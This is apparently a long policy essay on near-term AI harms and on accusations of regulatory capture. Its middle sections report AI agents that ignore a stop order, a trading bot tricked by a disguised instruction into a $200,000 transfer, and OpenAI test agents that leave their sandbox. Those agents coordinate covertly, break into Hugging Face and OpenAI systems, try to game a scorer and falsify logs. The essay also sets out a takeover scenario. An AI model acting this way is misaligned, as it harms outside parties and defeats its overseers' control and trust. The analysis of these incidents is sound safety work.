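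The figure also describes what people bring to the conversation, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and many of them would have had the same thoughts without an assistant. Suppose that in one week ChatGPT makes matters worse for 1% of the 1.35 million and better for 2%, so it harms 13,500 people and helps 27,000. If the percentages were reversed, it would harm more people than it helped, but OpenAI would publish the same 0.15%.

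The invented percentages also show how the families and OpenAI could both be partly right, since an assistant could help more people in crisis than it harms and still harm thousands every week. A court considering one death does not have to decide whether ChatGPT does more good than harm overall, but a regulator considering a ban on such conversations does.

### Help for people in crisis

Some users tell an assistant things they would tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died. Her case shows that an assistant can be the only one with a chance to persuade a user to talk to another person.

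Models seem to be getting better at using that chance. Transluce found that newer models more often direct people to human support. When clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that, in actual use, the updated model gave such answers 65% less often than the version of GPT-5 from two months earlier. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were desirable, so there is no perfect standard for a model to meet.

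All of this concerns the quality of the answers, but a good answer may not help the user. OpenAI could learn more about a new safeguard's effect on users by introducing it to randomly chosen groups at different times. It could compare how many people in each group contacted a helpline from the chat, or ask consenting users how they were doing a month later.

A safeguard also has to reach the person it is meant for. OpenAI now lets adults name a trusted contact whom it can alert in a crisis. But Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be a challenge for someone already in distress. An assistant could offer the feature during an ordinary conversation, long before the user needs it.

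### Agents with too much access

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, to help with her email. According to Atherton's roundup, the agent reportedly tried to delete her messages and did not stop when she told it to. Yue wrote on X that she had told it to ask before acting. She thought it had lost this instruction when the software condensed the earlier part of a long session to save space.

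If Yue is right about the cause, the agent made a mistake, and she was careless to give it the power to delete. If it had still had the instruction and carried on in order to finish the job, the incident would be closer to misalignment. The available evidence favours a mistake. Either way, the agent's failure to stop matters for the risks of autonomous AI, because controlling a misaligned agent also requires a stop command that works.

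Whether the incident is called careless use or early autonomous-system risk affects who is expected to act. Careless use suggests that users should grant fewer permissions, keep backups and watch what the agent does, while autonomous-system risk suggests that developers should be required to test whether their agents stop when told to and to report the ones that don't. Companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to prefer the first description. It is less convincing because Yue specializes in AI alignment, and if a specialist can lose control of an agent, advice to be careful will not protect many other people.

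It is unrealistic to expect users to watch an agent constantly. An agent that takes 500 actions a day and makes one serious error in every 10,000 would make one about every 20 days, and few people would still be paying close attention by then. A better remedy is a stop button that cuts off the agent's access to the account. Unlike a typed order to stop, the button works even if the model doesn't receive or follow the instruction, but the developer has to build it and the user has to know where it is.

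A month after Yue's incident, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees without permission to see it. If a person followed the advice without checking it, this case is closer to the lawyers' than to Yue's. The employer is in the best position to prevent a repeat. It can require a second person to approve any change to who can see sensitive data, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it.

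When an AI assistant has too much access, one person's carelessness can also make it easier for someone else to misuse it. In May 2026, a user on X reportedly sent a disguised instruction to a trading bot linked to Grok, and the bot transferred $200,000 in tokens. The sender intended the transfer, the model failed to recognise the trick, and whoever set up the bot had let it move that much money in response to a stranger's message. A spending limit would have reduced the loss even if the model had still been fooled.

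## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had told them to hack practice programs, but nobody had told them to attack a company. The attack is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks harm from autonomous AI is much further off than harm from misuse.

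### From a hacking test to an outside company

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers did not intend it, but an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so agents given those tasks could only give up or cheat.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from July 8. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. Most of what outsiders know about the next five days comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies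 AI safety.

On the first evening, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others. Hundreds joined shared projects to cheat on the test, and a few gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others.

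On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Most of the agents that OpenAI started had nothing to do with the attack. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were only 6% of them. That share mainly reflects how many agents found the board, so it is a poor guide to how many would have joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly took part.

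### Why the agents attacked

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, which they had worked out within hours of finding one another. However, the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its answer improperly.

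The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack did not improve any agent's score. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it agrees that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, which gave them time to try riskier ideas.

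Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that fed into the research model. It also found that training had reinforced the cheating. It thinks the agents learned to cooperate on tasks that called for it, then began cooperating on tasks where they weren't supposed to. This explanation is plausible, but no outside researcher has published a check of it.

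The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted, "This is arguably unauthorized," then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated for the same reason, and a different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. By the definitions in the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues, this was misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents did it knowingly. The attack also differs from the hacking that people directed using Claude, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target.

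### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They were originally due to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They had the stored messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read came from its last week.

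OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. One of the noted cuts covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, information that might have helped outsiders understand why the model behaved as it did.

The agreement excluded several questions that matter for predicting future attacks, such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The investigators could not run the research model themselves to find out.

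The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers had run on. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators caught none of them lying but could not rule it out.

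The numbers of agents and messages are the most certain findings, because they come largely from stored messages that the investigators could trace back to transcripts. The agents' motive is less certain, because the evidence for it is their written reasoning, much of which other AI agents selected and summarised. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified parts of the record of their actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

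METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing that the investigators valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that they knew a report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on the company's goodwill will always face this pressure. Other industries usually address it with a public body that has a legal right to the records.

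### The damage and the delay in noticing it

On July 16 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the attack affected customers' data. OpenAI later reported that agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

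The damage was modest for an intrusion that gave the agents administrator-level control of several groups of servers. A thief with the same access might have copied any data that would sell. The agents were looking for clues about a test, so the small losses are better evidence of the agents' goal than of the strength of the defences.

OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its agents' role the next day, and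 it told the public on July 21.

By then agents had spent almost a week breaking into OpenAI's own systems and had gained full control of a research computing cluster. This second attack has received less attention than the first, partly because it fell outside the period that METR and Redwood could examine.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help and shut it down. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company wanted to use leading American models to defend itself but had to use Chinese ones because of limits on the American models' hacking abilities. Those limits are meant to stop criminals, but here they hindered the victim of an attack that no criminal had ordered.

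### OpenAI's response and the lawsuits

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs and promised stricter isolation, less internet access and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning. It also postponed the release of its next model, Astra, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

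The company's policy may have required more than a delay. The version OpenAI adopted in 2025 defines a "critical" model as one that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If OpenAI develops such a model, it is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The journalist Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the attack seemed to meet this definition. OpenAI did not respond when Newton asked.

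On November 16 California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give investigators a full account of similar incidents. The state wants penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works.

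No court has yet tested these allegations, although OpenAI's own account supports part of the claim about missed signs. The company replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Other labs may have the same problem, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

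Four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### A warning sign or a security failure?

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, thinks the attack was a major warning and possibly the last clear one. The best-known cases of cheating from six months earlier involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents ran joint projects that outlasted the agents that started them. Cotra felt that, compared with those earlier cases, the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

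In Cotra's scenario, agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and interfere with the systems that should detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which the hidden agents recruit. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents gradually gain control. Cotra expected agents to become capable of the first step within about six months, but did not predict that they would complete the whole sequence in that time.

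"Halfway" is a judgment about how alarming the change was that can't be measured, but the argument does not depend on it. In July the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took more than a week to notice them. Agents that did try to hide might have gone unnoticed for much longer. In an interview quoted by Government Technology, Greenblatt also said that the incidents possible within one to three years could be far more extreme.

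Others see the attack as an ordinary failure of computer security. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, makes the fullest case for this view in his complaint, where he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was "very obviously" publicity first and an apology second. Some AI ethicists add that a company can evade responsibility by describing an attack as its AI's own choice.

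One can argue from the facts of the attack that autonomous danger is remote, although neither Bonta nor Hutchins does, and Bonta's complaint treats the danger as urgent. OpenAI told the agents to hack, gave them impossible tasks and a great deal of time, and removed some of the safeguards that its public models have. The agents were trying to get a passing score, did limited harm, and had no evident plan for anything beyond the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, supports this reading. METR wrote that agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish hard tasks, but that outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

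The attack also roughly fits the OpenAI and Harvard researcher's idea of "bounded misalignment", in which a model's failures remain related to its task. However, OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. An agent can start doing this without any grand ambition, and access that helps it cheat on a test can also be used for many other things.

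The agents were told to hack, which explains why they had the skill and habit of looking for flaws, but not why they chose this target. As KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". Like a locksmith's apprentice who is told to practise on a set of locks but burgles the examiner's office to see the marking scheme, the agents went well beyond the exercise.

Better security would probably have prevented the attack, and OpenAI is responsible for its absence. Whether the agents were misaligned is a separate question. A company needs strong containment for its agents only if they might do something it does not want, so a security failure of this kind is also evidence of risk from autonomous systems.

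### Counting other cases

METR had recorded 44 earlier incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from enclosed test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, while others made up results or hid what they had done. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger than any of these incidents, but most of its elements had appeared before.

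The 44 cases came from companies' published reports, their private disclosures to METR and METR's own tests. Like the entries in the AI Incident Database, they show that such behaviour occurs at several companies but not how often.

More cases emerged after July. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or gained access without permission. The advocacy groups' complaint cites press reports that agents entered an Australian government health database and, in a case involving an Anthropic model, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

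The increase from 44 to 80 does not establish a trend, because the two figures count different things. METR's list covers several companies and includes lies about finished work, while California's figure covers losses of control at OpenAI, which the state says has not supplied the details. People also began searching much harder for incidents after the attack.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has studied a different kind of evidence, transcripts that users share online. These have the considerable advantage of coming from real use rather than a laboratory, but they overrepresent misbehaviour because people rarely post a conversation in which nothing odd happened. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 100 out of 10 million sessions, and that users post 20 of those transcripts along with 1,980 ordinary ones. Misbehaviour would then be a thousand times as common in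 the posted transcripts (1%) as in all sessions (0.001%).

The number of known cases can also rise simply because posting such transcripts becomes fashionable. Misconduct that users don't notice never gets posted. The Hugging Face attack would not have appeared among the posted transcripts either, because it took place in an internal test, with no customer to see the transcript.

A developer can better estimate how often its agents commit violations because it holds every transcript. Each month, it could have outside reviewers check a random sample of sessions against one fixed definition of a violation, then publish the number of violations per 10,000 sessions. Rare, large attacks would still need separate investigation, since even a big sample would probably miss them.

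### What the attack changes about "nearer"

If "nearer" means that people have already observed the harm, misuse is no longer the only near danger, because the attack on Hugging Face had a real victim. Misuse still has a longer record and has caused much more harm. The people who used Claude for extortion and espionage attacked many more organisations, and the known damage at Hugging Face is small compared with what some of them stole.

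The second meaning concerns what is likely in the next few years. Further unprompted break-ins now look likely, because the conditions behind this one are common: hard tasks, many agents, long running times and monitoring that doesn't keep up with the agents. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and their developers may monitor them less effectively than OpenAI does. The attack is weaker evidence about catastrophe. It is a reason to raise the estimated probability, because large groups of agents ignored limits they had recognised, but one attack in pursuit of a test score cannot show how often agents will adopt a more dangerous goal.

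The attack changes the comparison most in the third sense, the level of capability each danger requires. For breaking into computers, the gap between helping a criminal and acting alone has almost closed, since these agents found a target, divided the work and got inside without anyone directing them. For a catastrophe, the gap is still substantial. In May METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation inside an AI company, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The July attack is consistent with that judgment. The attack on Hugging Face faded on July 12 after many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its own cluster a week later and began shutting down the tests that were still running.

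## The charge that warnings about misuse serve regulatory capture

In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for espionage, the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. According to The Stack, LeCun also said Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun thought the aim was to shut out competitors that release their models openly, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

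The White House had made the same charge against Anthropic a month earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The quarrel was partly about state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on them that the White House wanted, and then endorsed a California law (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025).

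Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that the company would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. He added that the California law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming startups would make no sense because Anthropic had tens of thousands as customers.

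Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and help their smaller competitors. Sacks then warned that a new regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

### How an industry can gain from regulation

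The theory behind the charge comes largely from the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can forbid, compel and tax, and an industry with enough political influence will try to turn those powers against its competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in this paper, his best known on the subject.

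Stigler thought most industries would prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share. He noted that the US airline regulator, created in 1938, had never let a new major airline start. Such limits can look like ordinary public protection. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road in both cases, so the stricter limit evidently protected the railways.

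Stigler also found that states with better highways tended to allow heavier trucks, so lawmakers apparently cared about the roads too. An essay in ProMarket criticises him for overclaiming when he wrote that regulation serves the industry "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman offered a milder version of the claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepted that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. For example, an established company can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small one can. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

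Political influence sometimes favours smaller firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest 3.8%. Stigler expected this pattern in industries with many firms, because small firms have votes and sympathetic politicians even when they have little market power. An exemption for small AI companies fits this pattern.

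Another of Stigler's examples weakens Amodei's argument about customers. Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. For Anthropic, a startup that builds an app on Claude is like bread because the app brings in revenue, while a startup that gives away a competing model is like margarine. Anthropic could want thousands of app makers to flourish and still gain if the competing model disappeared.

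Sincere people may support the same rule as firms that would profit from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) illustrates this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. The two groups don't need a secret agreement, and the Baptists may be right about the harm alcohol does.

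A rule that required companies to test whether their models help with biological weapons could attract similar support. A scientist might back it because they feared a pandemic, and a company might back it because it hoped rivals could not afford the tests. One company, or even one executive, can have both motives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, accepts that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

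### A fixed cost and two firms

Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $5 million a year on testing, lawyers and reports. The table shows the effect on two invented firms that each make a 15% profit on their revenue.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the law | $3 million | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
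| Cost as a share of revenue | 25% | 0.05% |
| Profit after the law | −$2 million | $1.495 billion |

The small firm now loses money and may close, while the large firm can easily afford the cost. But even if the large firm took over all the small firm's customers and made the same 15% on them, it would earn an extra $3 million, less than it spent on complying. It would need the customers of at least two such firms to come out ahead. A large company can therefore afford a rule easily and still be slightly worse off because of it.

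If the law exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, the small firm would pay nothing and the large one would capture no customers to offset its costs. This is a good answer to Sacks's worry about startups, but a weaker one to LeCun's worry about open models, because some of the companies that release them are very large.

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all called in writing for outside scrutiny of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

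### Four claims in one accusation

The accusation of regulatory capture usually combines four claims:

1. The danger is exaggerated.
2. The company would gain from the rule it wants.
3. The company warns about the danger because it would gain.
4. The rule would be bad for the public.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others, because each depends on different evidence.

Critics had good reason to doubt Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, since outsiders could not check it. LeCun's word "dubious" fits that estimate much better than it fits the broader warning that hackers use AI, which other companies' evidence supports. Volexity, a security company with no obvious reason to want open models banned, had published such evidence a month before Anthropic's report. Google and Microsoft have since described other AI-assisted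 attacks, or parts of them.

Even if the report was completely accurate, it was weak support for restricting open models in particular, because the hackers used Claude, which is closed. It showed that a closed model's safeguards had failed for a while and that the developer's monitoring had eventually worked. A senator could reasonably conclude that developers of closed models need stricter rules.

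Whether Anthropic would gain from a rule depends on how much compliance costs different firms, who is exempt, and which products customers would switch to. The espionage report contains no evidence about any of these. People can estimate them before a law passes and check the estimates afterwards by counting how many developers stop releasing models and seeing where their customers go.

A company's motive is harder to establish. The best evidence would be internal messages showing that staff chose a proposal for its effect on rivals. Without such messages, a partial test is whether the company keeps its position when doing so could hurt its business. Amodei has called for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release, which could delay Anthropic's own products. This is evidence of sincerity, though a company confident of passing any test might also want strict tests.

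In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. This is one journalist's impression, but it is plausible. Even sincere warnings could serve regulatory capture, though, just as bootleggers profited from the sincere efforts of Yandle's Baptists.

A rule is bad for the public if it does more harm than it prevents, including any harm from reduced competition. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, and the AI industry has far fewer competitors, so losing one to regulation would matter more. Sacks also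 argues that models would wait a long time for approval while China's developers carried on. This is an objection to slow approval, and it would apply even if every company calling for regulation had selfless motives.

A motive for raising an alarm can make an unverified report less convincing, but it does not show that the report is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some danger is serious. A neutral expert would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger was serious and 10% of the time if it was not, so the expert's alarm should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. A company that wants regulation might raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger was serious and 60% if it was not, so its alarm should raise the estimate only to 60%. If the company would raise the alarm equally often in either case, the estimate should stay at 50%. The motive is no reason to go lower,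 and it hardly matters once victims or investigators have confirmed the facts.

### Who holds the evidence

The critics' case is strongest when warnings about misuse can't be confirmed, which is often. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI meets all three. Lawmakers who know they don't understand AI turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

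Anthropic chooses which cases of hacking with its closed models to publish. These cases usually end with the company detecting and banning the hackers, partly because it cannot describe the ones it missed. Nobody can publish similar reports about an open model running on criminals' own computers, because no developer sees their requests. A lawmaker who read only company reports could easily overestimate how well closed models are guarded, and would learn little about how often people misuse open ones.

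The same control over information lets a company understate a danger. Florida alleges that OpenAI hid serious risks from ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the independent report on the Hugging Face attack. A company may want to stress a danger when asking for a rule and minimise it when defending a lawsuit. Knowing that a company has an interest is therefore not enough to tell whether its published evidence overstates or understates the danger.

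An outside reviewer could reduce both problems. If a company gave the reviewer its complete list of accounts banned for serious misuse, the reviewer could pick a random sample, contact the people apparently harmed and publish what those people confirmed. The company could still keep customers' names and details that would help criminals out of the published findings, but it would no longer choose the cases.

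### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied industry influence through 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted influence as capture only if it produced a policy that went against the public interest, so successful lobbying alone was not enough.

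In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others. They mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and companies gaining influence over academic research in ten. In nine, they described companies managing information, usually by withholding it. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

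Most of them feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all, the opposite of what Sacks and LeCun describe. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One said developers were not yet trying to build barriers to competition because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought the idea did not apply when training a model cost a billion dollars, since that would keep most competitors out anyway. However, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

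Seventeen interviews can show how companies exert influence, but not how common or effective each method is. One reason for dismissing the fear about competition also no longer holds. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, and Kahn reports that it had reached $65 billion by August 2026. Companies that earn this much have a market position worth protecting, so the same experts might answer differently today.

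A newer study also found that the most common arguments were against regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most of them Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. The most common argument used to justify such behaviour was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15.

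These numbers depend heavily on judgment. Two people read each article, and before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. A quarter of the articles also came from a collection the researchers had shared because it dealt with regulation and capture. The list of mechanisms has an entry for companies that play down risks but none specifically for companies that exaggerate them, although the entries for hype and "speculative studies" could cover some cases. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

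*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information related to AI. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, contrary to one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

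Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory. But their count of citations cannot measure influence, because an AI company that describes what it found in its private logs may cite nothing and still tell officials something nobody else knows. Comments are also the most visible way to influence a rule, and most of the methods that worried the experts interviewed in 2024 happen outside the comment process.

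None of the three studies traced a warning about misuse to a particular rule. Researchers could do this by comparing successive drafts of a law with what each company had asked for, then working out which firms gained from the changes that stayed in the final version. They would need private proposals as well as public ones, but lawmakers could disclose the private ones without revealing anything about how to misuse a model.

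### An older charge and its new target

LeCun first made the charge in response to warnings that advanced AI might escape human control and threaten humanity, rather than warnings about misuse. In October 2023, days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, he accused the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI of "massive corporate lobbying". He said that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

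Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied seeking regulatory capture. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he said people had to deal with three separate kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by people with bad aims, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control.

Warnings about misuse are harder to dismiss as exaggerated than warnings about extinction, because misuse has victims, court records and traces on other companies' computers. Nobody can inspect a past case of human extinction, so people who doubt that warning naturally ask who benefits from it. But the suspicion that closed developers would gain is stronger for misuse, because the most obvious remedy is to monitor users, and only a developer that runs its own model can do that. By contrast, a requirement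 to test whether a model might escape control could apply to both open and closed developers.

The people who make the charge have interests too. When LeCun first made it, he worked for Meta, one of the largest companies releasing open models. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture and cited LeCun's as an example. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. Opponents of strict rules also spend heavily. According to Birhane and colleagues, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

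These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims as carefully as Anthropic's. There is some evidence that LeCun's view does not simply follow his employer's interests. By June 2026 he had left Meta, and the US government was blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he compared the block to banning the printing press, even though it was hurting the company he had accused of wanting to regulate its rivals out of existence.

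## Rules made in the name of misuse, and who bears their cost

In June 2026, LeCun condemned the US government's restrictions on two Anthropic models, which it had imposed because it feared people would use them for hacking. The case fits his theory of regulatory capture poorly, because Anthropic was the company that critics had accused of wanting such rules. Other rules and proposals fit the theory better. They differ in the harm they address, who must comply and who ends up bearing the burden.

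### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

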